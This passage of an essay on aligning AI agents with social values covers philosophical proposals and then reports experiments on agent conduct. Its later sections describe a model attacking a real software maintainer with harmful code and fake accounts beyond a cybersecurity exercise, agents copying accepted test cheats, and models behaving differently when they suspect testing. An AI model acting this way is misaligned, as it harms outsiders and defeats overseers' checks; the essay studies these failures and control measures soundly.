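Kim and colleagues call alignment mimetic if it copies what people do, say or prefer, and anchored if it ties a machine to independently justified values or principles. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in cases that moral philosophers recognise as exceptions, such as lying to a gunman who wants to know where your spouse is. Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which principles set the conditions under which an act is permissible and observation establishes whether those conditions hold.

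*Taking Principles Seriously* proposes three principles. The first, generalisation, requires that someone who acts for certain reasons can rationally believe that those reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted in the same way. A plan by agent *a* to do *A* for reasons *C* passes only if:

◇ₐP(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*))

Here P means that something is physically possible, ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it, and ⇒ₓ means that *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. Kim and colleagues apply this to an autonomous ambulance:

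1. The designer plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner.
2. The test requires the designer to imagine that every ambulance does this on every trip, including trips that are not emergencies.
3. Researchers find out how drivers would react. Suppose most would start to ignore sirens.
4. The siren would then no longer save time, so the plan defeats its own reason and is unethical.

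A plan to use the siren only in emergencies should pass, because drivers already give way when sirens are used that way. The researchers don't need to ask whether people approve of misusing sirens.

Local values can still affect the result. The second principle requires the action with the greatest expected benefit among those that pass the other tests. In some places, drivers think it wrong to push into traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. A self-driving car should therefore wait where drivers think pushing in is wrong, because doing so could cause a crash, but it might not have to wait where they make room.

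The third principle forbids plans that the agent must believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues list enslavement alongside murder as an extreme violation because it interferes with so many of the plans a person might have. Enslavement would still be a violation if every free person in the society approved of it.

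The village case is more difficult because the principles, as stated, seem to allow either result. A lower-caste family plans to move into an empty house, and its neighbours plan to keep it out. The autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, and a plan is unethical if it fails the benefit test. Suppose the points measure real benefits. If the neighbours' plan counts as ethical, separation brings the greatest benefit, so the family's plan fails the test and stopping the family does not violate the principle. If the family's plan counts as ethical, the neighbours' plan violates autonomy and is excluded from the comparison. A designer could avoid this ambiguity by giving autonomy priority over benefit, but that is a further moral choice.

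Kim and colleagues mainly want to show how principles and observations can work together, so they do not defend their principles in detail. They succeed, and their method gives social values a clear but limited role. However, it does little to help designers who disagree about the principles.

### A floor beneath social values

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, June 2026) proposes constraints that refer less directly to moral theory. An AI system should be competent, and should pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan call this a floor. Above it, systems should adapt to local language and customs and to real differences in values, such as how far people put family before individual ambition. Systems should not adapt to values that violate the floor.

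Kazeev and Phan argue that such values are common. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child requires physical punishment, and hundreds of millions of people accept practices such as caste segregation. They also report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone could give either answer as a complaint. Their finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon call accepting a bribe "never justifiable" is better evidence of what people value.

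Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge that the floor is itself a Western product by distinguishing a standard's origin from what it measures. We can check accuracy against reality and competence against results, whereas we can learn a society's view of gender roles only by asking its members. This is a good reason to trust an accurate agent in any culture. But the floor probably does not rule out slavery. Where slavery is legal, an agent could keep a plantation's accounts competently, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan measure lawfulness by how predictably and impersonally officials apply rules, whatever the rules contain, so a slave code can score well. They could reply that slavery gives owners arbitrary power, which they also oppose. That seems right, but it assumes that enslaved people have a claim to protection from such power, which is a moral principle about what people are owed.

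Caste segregation raises the same difficulty where the law permits it. Requiring accuracy would stop an agent from repeating falsehoods about lower-caste families, but some villagers may want to live apart from them without believing anything false. The floor therefore needs at least one principle about how people should treat one another.

### Social values as evidence

Defenders of social models can accept such a principle and still give a society's values some weight. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about alignment but not as its final standard, and notes that popular support for a discriminatory policy would not make the policy just.

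A widespread moral belief is better evidence if people with different interests hold it, and worse if it suits the people who hold it. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to break promises for trivial reasons, although most people would sometimes gain from doing so. Slaveholders' approval of slavery deserves little weight because they profited from it. On Marta's street, every established member benefits from making newcomers wait, so the agent should be suspicious of their agreement. It should also give the new family's view more weight than it would if it only counted heads.

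Social values also matter when they are not evidence of a deeper truth. If people at a funeral regard a bright red coat as an insult, wearing one will hurt them, even if no colour is disrespectful in itself. An agent that didn't know this could not treat them well. These considerations support Premise 5, which requires only that an agent take a society's values into account. They don't show that an agent should obey those values whatever they are.

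### Internal critics and reflective equilibrium

Some people in a society usually object to its worst practices. Forty-five delegates opposed the exclusion of Black voters in Pennsylvania. In 1852, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and condemned the United States for betraying them. An agent that had modelled American values well would have recorded both the widespread acceptance of slavery and the commitment to liberty that Douglass used to argue against it.

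One reason to model different groups separately is that averaging their values could hide a small group of critics. But a model that includes the critics would not show that they are right. Societies also have members who want to restore old injustices, and an agent needs some way to tell them apart from the critics.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is one way to do this. People compare their considered judgments about particular cases with general principles and with their background theories, and revise any of these until they fit together. Suppose the neighbours justify the one-year wait with the principle that people should contribute before they take, but also agree that the retired man with the bad hip should get help, although he has contributed nothing. They could resolve the conflict by revising the principle to require contributions only from people able to make them.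 The new family can start contributing this week, so the revised principle gives no reason to make it wait a year.

The neighbours could also restore consistency by refusing to help the man, and the method doesn't require them to choose the kinder revision. Similarly, slaveholders might bring their judgments and principles into agreement without giving up slavery. Background theories make this harder, because many defences of slavery relied on false beliefs about enslaved people. An agent could point out these false beliefs, but it would have fewer arguments to use with someone who had none and just wanted unpaid labour.

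Neuman suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, finding inconsistent judgments and devising counterexamples. The same paper makes a more ambitious proposal about Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Critics object that nobody can forget their own position, and that trying may hide what people learn from being poor or from suffering racism. A language model has no such position, and it learns from text by people in many different positions. Neuman therefore raises the possibility that it could approach impartiality by combining their perspectives into a "view from everywhere".

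Neuman treats this as a hypothesis and notes that a model may instead average its training text or repeat the values of powerful institutions. Slavery shows how serious that problem could be. Several American states prohibited teaching enslaved people to read or write, so text from those states would contain far more of the owners' opinions than of the enslaved people's. A model trained on it would lack the views of people who could not publish, so it would not have a view from everywhere.

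### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel accepts that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. But he thinks designers should look for principles that people can regard as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People hold many reasonable views about value, and even designers who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it. Imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

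Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are a promising example because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from it and those who lose out. The third is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule.

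Rights against physical violence have wide support but give an agent little guidance beyond not harming anyone, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found convergence on five themes, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share of the sets, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

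Gabriel would limit how far AI may support oppressive practices, even popular ones. His approach can justify this because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. A slaveholder would reject that starting point, so the approach is not neutral between him and the people he enslaves. Giving up neutrality here is reasonable, and designers should be open about it. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with bad values may endorse those values when they negotiate, but that danger is smaller if the negotiators must first accept one another as equals.

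### Relativist and constructivist defences

Relativists deny that there is a moral standard outside all societies. On the simplest version of their view, a moral claim is true or false only relative to a society's standards. "Slavery is wrong" is then true relative to ours, and was false relative to the standards of some societies that practised it. Hume's gap no longer seems troubling on this view, because "ought" always means "ought, by these standards", and researchers can discover a society's standards. Relativists can also explain why Moore's question seems open, because someone who asks whether her society's values are right may be thinking of another group's standards.

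If a society's standards are whatever most of its members accept, an abolitionist in a society that accepted slavery was wrong by definition. Relativists can avoid this conclusion by counting a society's deeper commitments among its standards, so that Frederick Douglass could be right about what American values required. But a society might have no deeper commitment that condemns slavery.

Relativism also gives weaker support to obedient agents than it may seem to. The rule that every agent should follow local values applies to all societies, but relativists cannot claim that it holds independently of anyone's standards. They must also decide which society counts as local, since the village, the lower-caste families and the country may have different standards.

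Other views deny that values are objective without claiming that they are relative. LaCroix and Luccioni describe error theory, which holds that all moral claims are false. Premise 5 would then be false, but so would the claim that slavery is wrong, so error theory supports neither side. Gabriel argues that even without objective values, it may be wise to align AI with a community's moral beliefs because such beliefs help people cooperate. But this reason is practical, and it could also apply to segregated villages, since they too can cooperate well.

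Constructivists offer a more promising defence. They hold that correct moral principles are the ones that a suitable process of reasoning would produce, and that there are no moral facts independent of such a process. Rawls, for example, asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. On this view, moral standards depend on human reasoning but not on the opinions of any actual society, whose members may not have reasoned well. Social values can be material for this reasoning without being correct as they stand.

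Constructivists disagree about how many moral assumptions to build into the process. If everyone in it must count as free and equal, the process rules out slavery almost immediately. If people start only from what they already value, a slaveholder with consistent values might be able to justify slavery. The second version assumes less but gives enslaved people less protection.

### The risk of freezing current values

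Many societies that once accepted slavery later rejected it. An agent that acted on current values might delay such changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) studies this risk, known as value lock-in, with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values and, in conversation, pulls the user back towards the values it has learned. Meanwhile, the values that would best suit current conditions keep changing.

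For a single user, the model has two equations:

rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's record of them, and *E* is the values that suit current conditions. The assistant's influence is α, the speed at which it updates its record is λ, and the speed at which the user learns from experience is *w*. If conditions change at a steady rate, the user eventually trails behind them by a fixed time:

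lag = (1/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

In the main simulations, α and λ are usually 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. With these numbers, a user with no assistant would be 20 steps behind, and a user with one would be 40 steps behind. The lag would rise to 120 steps if the assistant updated its record five times more slowly, and fall to 22 if it updated almost immediately (λ = 1).

Users may not notice the problem. In the model, they rely on the assistant as long as its record matches their own values, even if both are out of date. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues also consider how institutions that follow public opinion can slow changes in conditions themselves. Their formula implies that if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, conditions would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants at the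 usual settings, the fraction falls to a third. They call the effect "double stagnation".

They prove that, for a single user under steady change, more influence from the assistant always worsens the overall fit with current conditions. This follows largely from their assumptions that the assistant always pulls the user towards the past and that the user always does better by adapting. They acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish good changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values might protect people when, for example, a society abandons human rights.

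The same limitation affects the proposed remedy, which is to weaken an assistant's influence when its user's values no longer suit current conditions. In a country that was becoming a dictatorship, the people whose values least suited conditions might be those who still cared about free speech. The assistant would stop reinforcing their values when they most needed support. Faster updating is safer in one respect, because it lets people change their minds without requiring the assistant to know which direction is right, but it also means the assistant will quickly follow them into a mistake.

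An agent that serves a whole community could also cause a kind of lock-in that this model leaves out. If the agent on Marta's street enforced the one-year wait, its records would contain no cases of a new family getting help in its first week and returning the favour in its second. The neighbours would have less chance to learn that their rule was unnecessary, and they might still support it in a new survey.

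## Whether agents given social values act on them

Even if the designers on Marta's street gave their agent an accurate model of the neighbours' values and a sound principle for deciding which ones deserve weight, it could still treat people badly. Premise 6 requires that agents can act on a model of social values, and the model's accuracy doesn't show that they will. Researchers have proved that simple agents in small simulated worlds will behave ethically under certain assumptions. Experiments with language models, which run most general-purpose agents, are less reassuring.

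### Environments that reward ethical conduct

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar developed a way to design environments with a formal guarantee that an agent pursuing its own objective will also learn to behave ethically. The agent receives one reward for its task and another for ethical conduct, which the designer multiplies by a weight before adding the two together. The weight has to be large enough that any policy with the highest total reward is also fully ethical.

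Take the scheduling agent that could tell volunteers about the retired man's medical history without his permission. Suppose that telling them adds 0.2 to the task reward for each later visit and takes 1 from the ethical reward. Over *n* visits, keeping the secret earns the higher total if the ethical weight *w* satisfies:

*w* > 0.2 × *n*

If the agent will arrange at most 50 visits, any weight above 10 is enough. This partly answers the worry that a weighted sum cannot represent an absolute duty. In a finite environment, an agent can gain only a limited amount by breaking a duty, so a designer who knows the limit can choose a weight large enough to outweigh the gain. But if the group keeps the agent running for 500 visits, the threshold rises to 100, and an agent with a weight of 11 will tell the volunteers.

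The guarantee also assumes that at least one policy satisfies the ethical requirement in full. If Marta had promised the same Saturday morning to two neighbours, no policy would keep both promises, and the designer would have to decide which breach was worse. Because the guarantee applies to the best policy, the agent must also learn well enough to find it, which is realistic in a small simulation but much less so on a real street.

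A proof that an agent will act on its ethical reward does not show that the reward is correct. If the reward used the faulty uHelp formula for balanced give and take, the agent would be guaranteed to favour members who ask for more than they offer.

### Public input into written principles

Nobody can list every situation a language model might meet, so developers have no comparable proof. They train models on people's comparisons of responses, on written principles, or on both. A developer who wants the principles to reflect a society's values can ask the public to choose them.

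In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained one model on the principles with broad support and another on principles it had written itself. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics.

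This is good evidence that a developer can adopt the public's principles without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence for modelling social value systems. The project kept only principles with broad support, leaving out those on which groups disagreed, so the model learned one consensus instead of several rankings. Both models also learned from written principles, so the comparison tests the effect of changing who chose the principles, not whether values are a better guide than preferences.

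Bias tests also measure how a model answers questions about people, so an agent that gives unbiased answers might still put the new family at the bottom of every rota.

### Whose values language models express

Language models have leanings before anyone gives them a society's principles. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports that earlier studies repeatedly found a lean towards Western, educated and liberal views, even when researchers told a model to answer as someone else. The studies it cites are from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since replaced the models they covered.

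Atif and colleagues tested whether somewhat newer models can keep to an assigned set of values in conversation. They built 1,238 personas from World Values Survey respondents and gave each one demographic details, a value profile and a randomly chosen communication style. The profile placed the persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Pairs of personas from different cultures then discussed topics such as the retirement age or limits on farmers' water use, and each persona kept a summary of its earlier conversations. Another language model judged which values each persona had expressed.

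| Model | Clearly expressed the assigned values | The same, without demographic details | Values changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

With all three models, fewer than half of the personas clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. Personas with a persuasive style were especially likely to fail. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade leads a model to use whatever arguments work best, even if they don't fit the persona's values.

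Removing the demographic details seemed to help a great deal, but the comparison is not quite fair. The test without them used only 82 personas, spread evenly across the possible value profiles, while the full sample had a larger share of personas with moderate values on both scales. Moderate values were harder for the models to express, so some of the improvement may come from the smaller share of these personas.

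At the start, 10.3% of personas had traditional, survival-oriented profiles. By the end, the judge put 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas and 39.2% of Gemma's in that category, so the models' errors did not simply lean towards the West. This is nearly the opposite of the liberal lean in earlier studies. The topics may be partly responsible, since many concerned jobs, prices or benefits, and people with all sorts of values mention economic security when they discuss unemployment payments.

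Whatever the cause, the results give reason to doubt the easiest way to build a social model, which is to describe a group's values in a prompt and trust a language model to represent them. If the agent on Marta's street consulted simulated neighbours instead of real ones, more than half of the simulated ones might not express the values in their descriptions.

### Giving the right answer and acting on it

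An agent that can state a group's values correctly may still not act on them. Atif and colleagues cite research by Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found in 2025 that models' choices in concrete scenarios often differ from their stated values.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a more serious gap after one of its own tests went wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the cybersecurity exercise it was working on. It tried to get harmful code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise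 in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off.

One possible explanation is that the model did not recognise the harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the incident in a simulation without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, which it used to continue the task, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

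With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred one.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

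In many runs, the possibility of harm may not have come up. When a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. This resembles Oyserman's finding that values affect people's judgments mainly when something brings those values to mind. It also suggests an advantage of value-aware agents. An agent that has to score every option on every value must consider harm at each step, even if nobody asks about it.

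But the scores would depend on how the agent describes its situation. An agent that gave great weight to harm could still go ahead if it had already classified the victim as simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely cause is training that favours finishing tasks, though they have only indirect evidence.

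The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually described the results it received as fabricated, so its figure is hard to interpret.

Low attack rates do not always reflect better values. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Anthropic's newer models had rates between 0% and 1%, and their reasoning was usually about harm or the limits of the exercise. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this.

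These experiments cover only cybersecurity, so we cannot infer from them how often an agent that organises a rota would break a promise. But they show that a model's answers to ethical questions are poor evidence of how it behaves during a long task. Much of the evidence about values in language models, including the tests of the public's principles, consists of such answers and so has the same weakness.

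### How values and misconduct spread among agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, where each one reads what others have written. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far this changes the values an agent expresses. For each of 56 values from Schwartz's original questionnaire, they asked an agent ten yes-or-no questions, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 10. Before answering, the agent saw the responses of five other agents. The researchers had pushed some of these towards strong support for the value or strong rejection of it. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

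*y* = β*x* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the responses the agent saw, *y* is the agent's own score, and *c* is a constant. The slope β measures how easily the agent is swayed. It averaged 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, the small model that Liu and colleagues used most. If the other agents' average score fell by 5 points, this model's score would fall by about 2.8. Across the five models they tested, the average β ranged from 0.32 to 0.61.

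Agents were hard to sway about true friendship and self-discipline, but much easier to sway about being influential or preserving a public image. Values concerned with other people's welfare were the most stable broad group, but their average β was still 0.45. Varied responses had more influence than near-identical ones with about the same average score.

A shift in one agent's values can pass to the next agent. Suppose agents work in layers, and each agent reads all the responses from the layer before. If each layer passed on a fraction β of the shift it received, 94% of the original shift would remain after three layers for a value with a β of 0.98. About a fifth would remain with a β of 0.59, and only 2% with a β of 0.28. Simulations with three such values followed this general pattern, with the shift fading slowly for the first value and quickly for the last.

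This seems to conflict with the small changes that Atif and colleagues found after repeated conversations, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues exposed agents to deliberately extreme opinions and recorded every movement on a ten-point scale, whereas Atif and colleagues counted only changes that moved a persona into a different category. Atif and colleagues also compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history. Because that history included the first two and averaged only about six conversations, the comparison probably understates change.

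Both studies concern the values agents express, while *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what agents do. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and they could report the fault instead. Working alone, agents using one OpenAI model broke this rule in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

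The system's approval had a large effect on copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also copied cheats that the system had rejected, so approval explains only part of the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who later saw a cheat in the record then cheated. Vaid points out that a cheat also shows other agents a method that passes the test.

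In another experiment, Vaid told agents that the record only described what teammates had done. This instruction applied Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, but it had little effect. Copying by one model fell from 86% to 80%.

The results suggest a risk in having agents learn a society's values by observation, as Murukannaiah and colleagues want. In Vaid's teams, an automated check mistakenly approved cheating, and most agents followed that approval rather than a written rule. If the app on Marta's street once accepted a false claim about hours worked, an agent that learned from accepted claims might treat lying about hours as allowed by the group.

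Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

The evidence on whether cheating becomes a habit is mixed. Among agents whose first record was blank, 32% cheated on the next problem, compared with 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat the first time, even though their second record was also blank. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first agent, 39% cheated. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

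Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so language models can avoid copying. However, Vaid's tasks all had the same kind of fault, and he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Rules that put human control first

If agents cannot reliably act on values, designers might do better to make sure that people can stop them. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, with the guiding idea that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it in an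 interview with Reuters as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

THE Journal, a trade publication, reported the same month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement addresses a fault that Järviniemi and colleagues suspect in Mythos 5, a tendency to put finishing the task before everything else. These requirements are also easier to check than a requirement to be fair, because observers can agree that an agent stopped when told to even if they disagree about whether its rota was fair.

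However, a rule about control works only if the model follows it. Vaid's agents had explicit instructions not to cheat, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after reading that it must not. Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so nobody knows how well models will follow it. Control from outside the model is more dependable. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend environments in which a model could do no harm even if it tried, and monitoring by other models. They warn that invalid justifications could mislead a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning.

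Human control also does not settle what people should use an agent for. In the village divided by caste, an agent that followed every instruction from the council would segregate the houses and stop when told to. Someone has to decide which instructions are acceptable and whose interests count, and a model of social values could help by showing who would object and why. Human control is a sensible safeguard for an agent that uses such a model, but it does not replace the model.

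### A direct comparison of preferences and values

None of these experiments compares an agent trained on preferences with an otherwise identical agent that models social values. The Swiss train study compared models with and without named values, but it measured how well the models predicted choices, not how an agent behaved.

A fair comparison could use three copies of one language model and recruit participants from several mutual-aid groups, including newcomers who want to join. Researchers would train the first copy on participants' choices between pairs of rotas. The second would learn each person's values separately, and the third would also learn what each group means by its values and how rankings of them differ within the group. All three would need the same amount of participants' time, because an hour-long interview yields more information than a few clicks, and better results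 from the third copy might otherwise show only that interviews are useful.

The agents would then run simulated groups for several weeks. Sometimes they could complete more jobs by breaking a promise or revealing private information, and sometimes they would work alongside an agent whose misconduct the system had accepted. The researchers would also move them to a community with a different understanding of fairness, where a social model should have its clearest advantage. The people affected, including the newcomers, would judge each agent's conduct without knowing how it had learned.

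If the third copy behaved no better than the second, designers would have little practical reason to model societies as well as individuals. If neither behaved better than the first, explicit values would still be useful mainly because people could inspect them.

If one agent broke promises in 10% of runs and another in 5%, researchers would need only about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Making the simulation convincing would be harder, because an agent that recognised it as a test might keep promises there that it would break on Marta's street.
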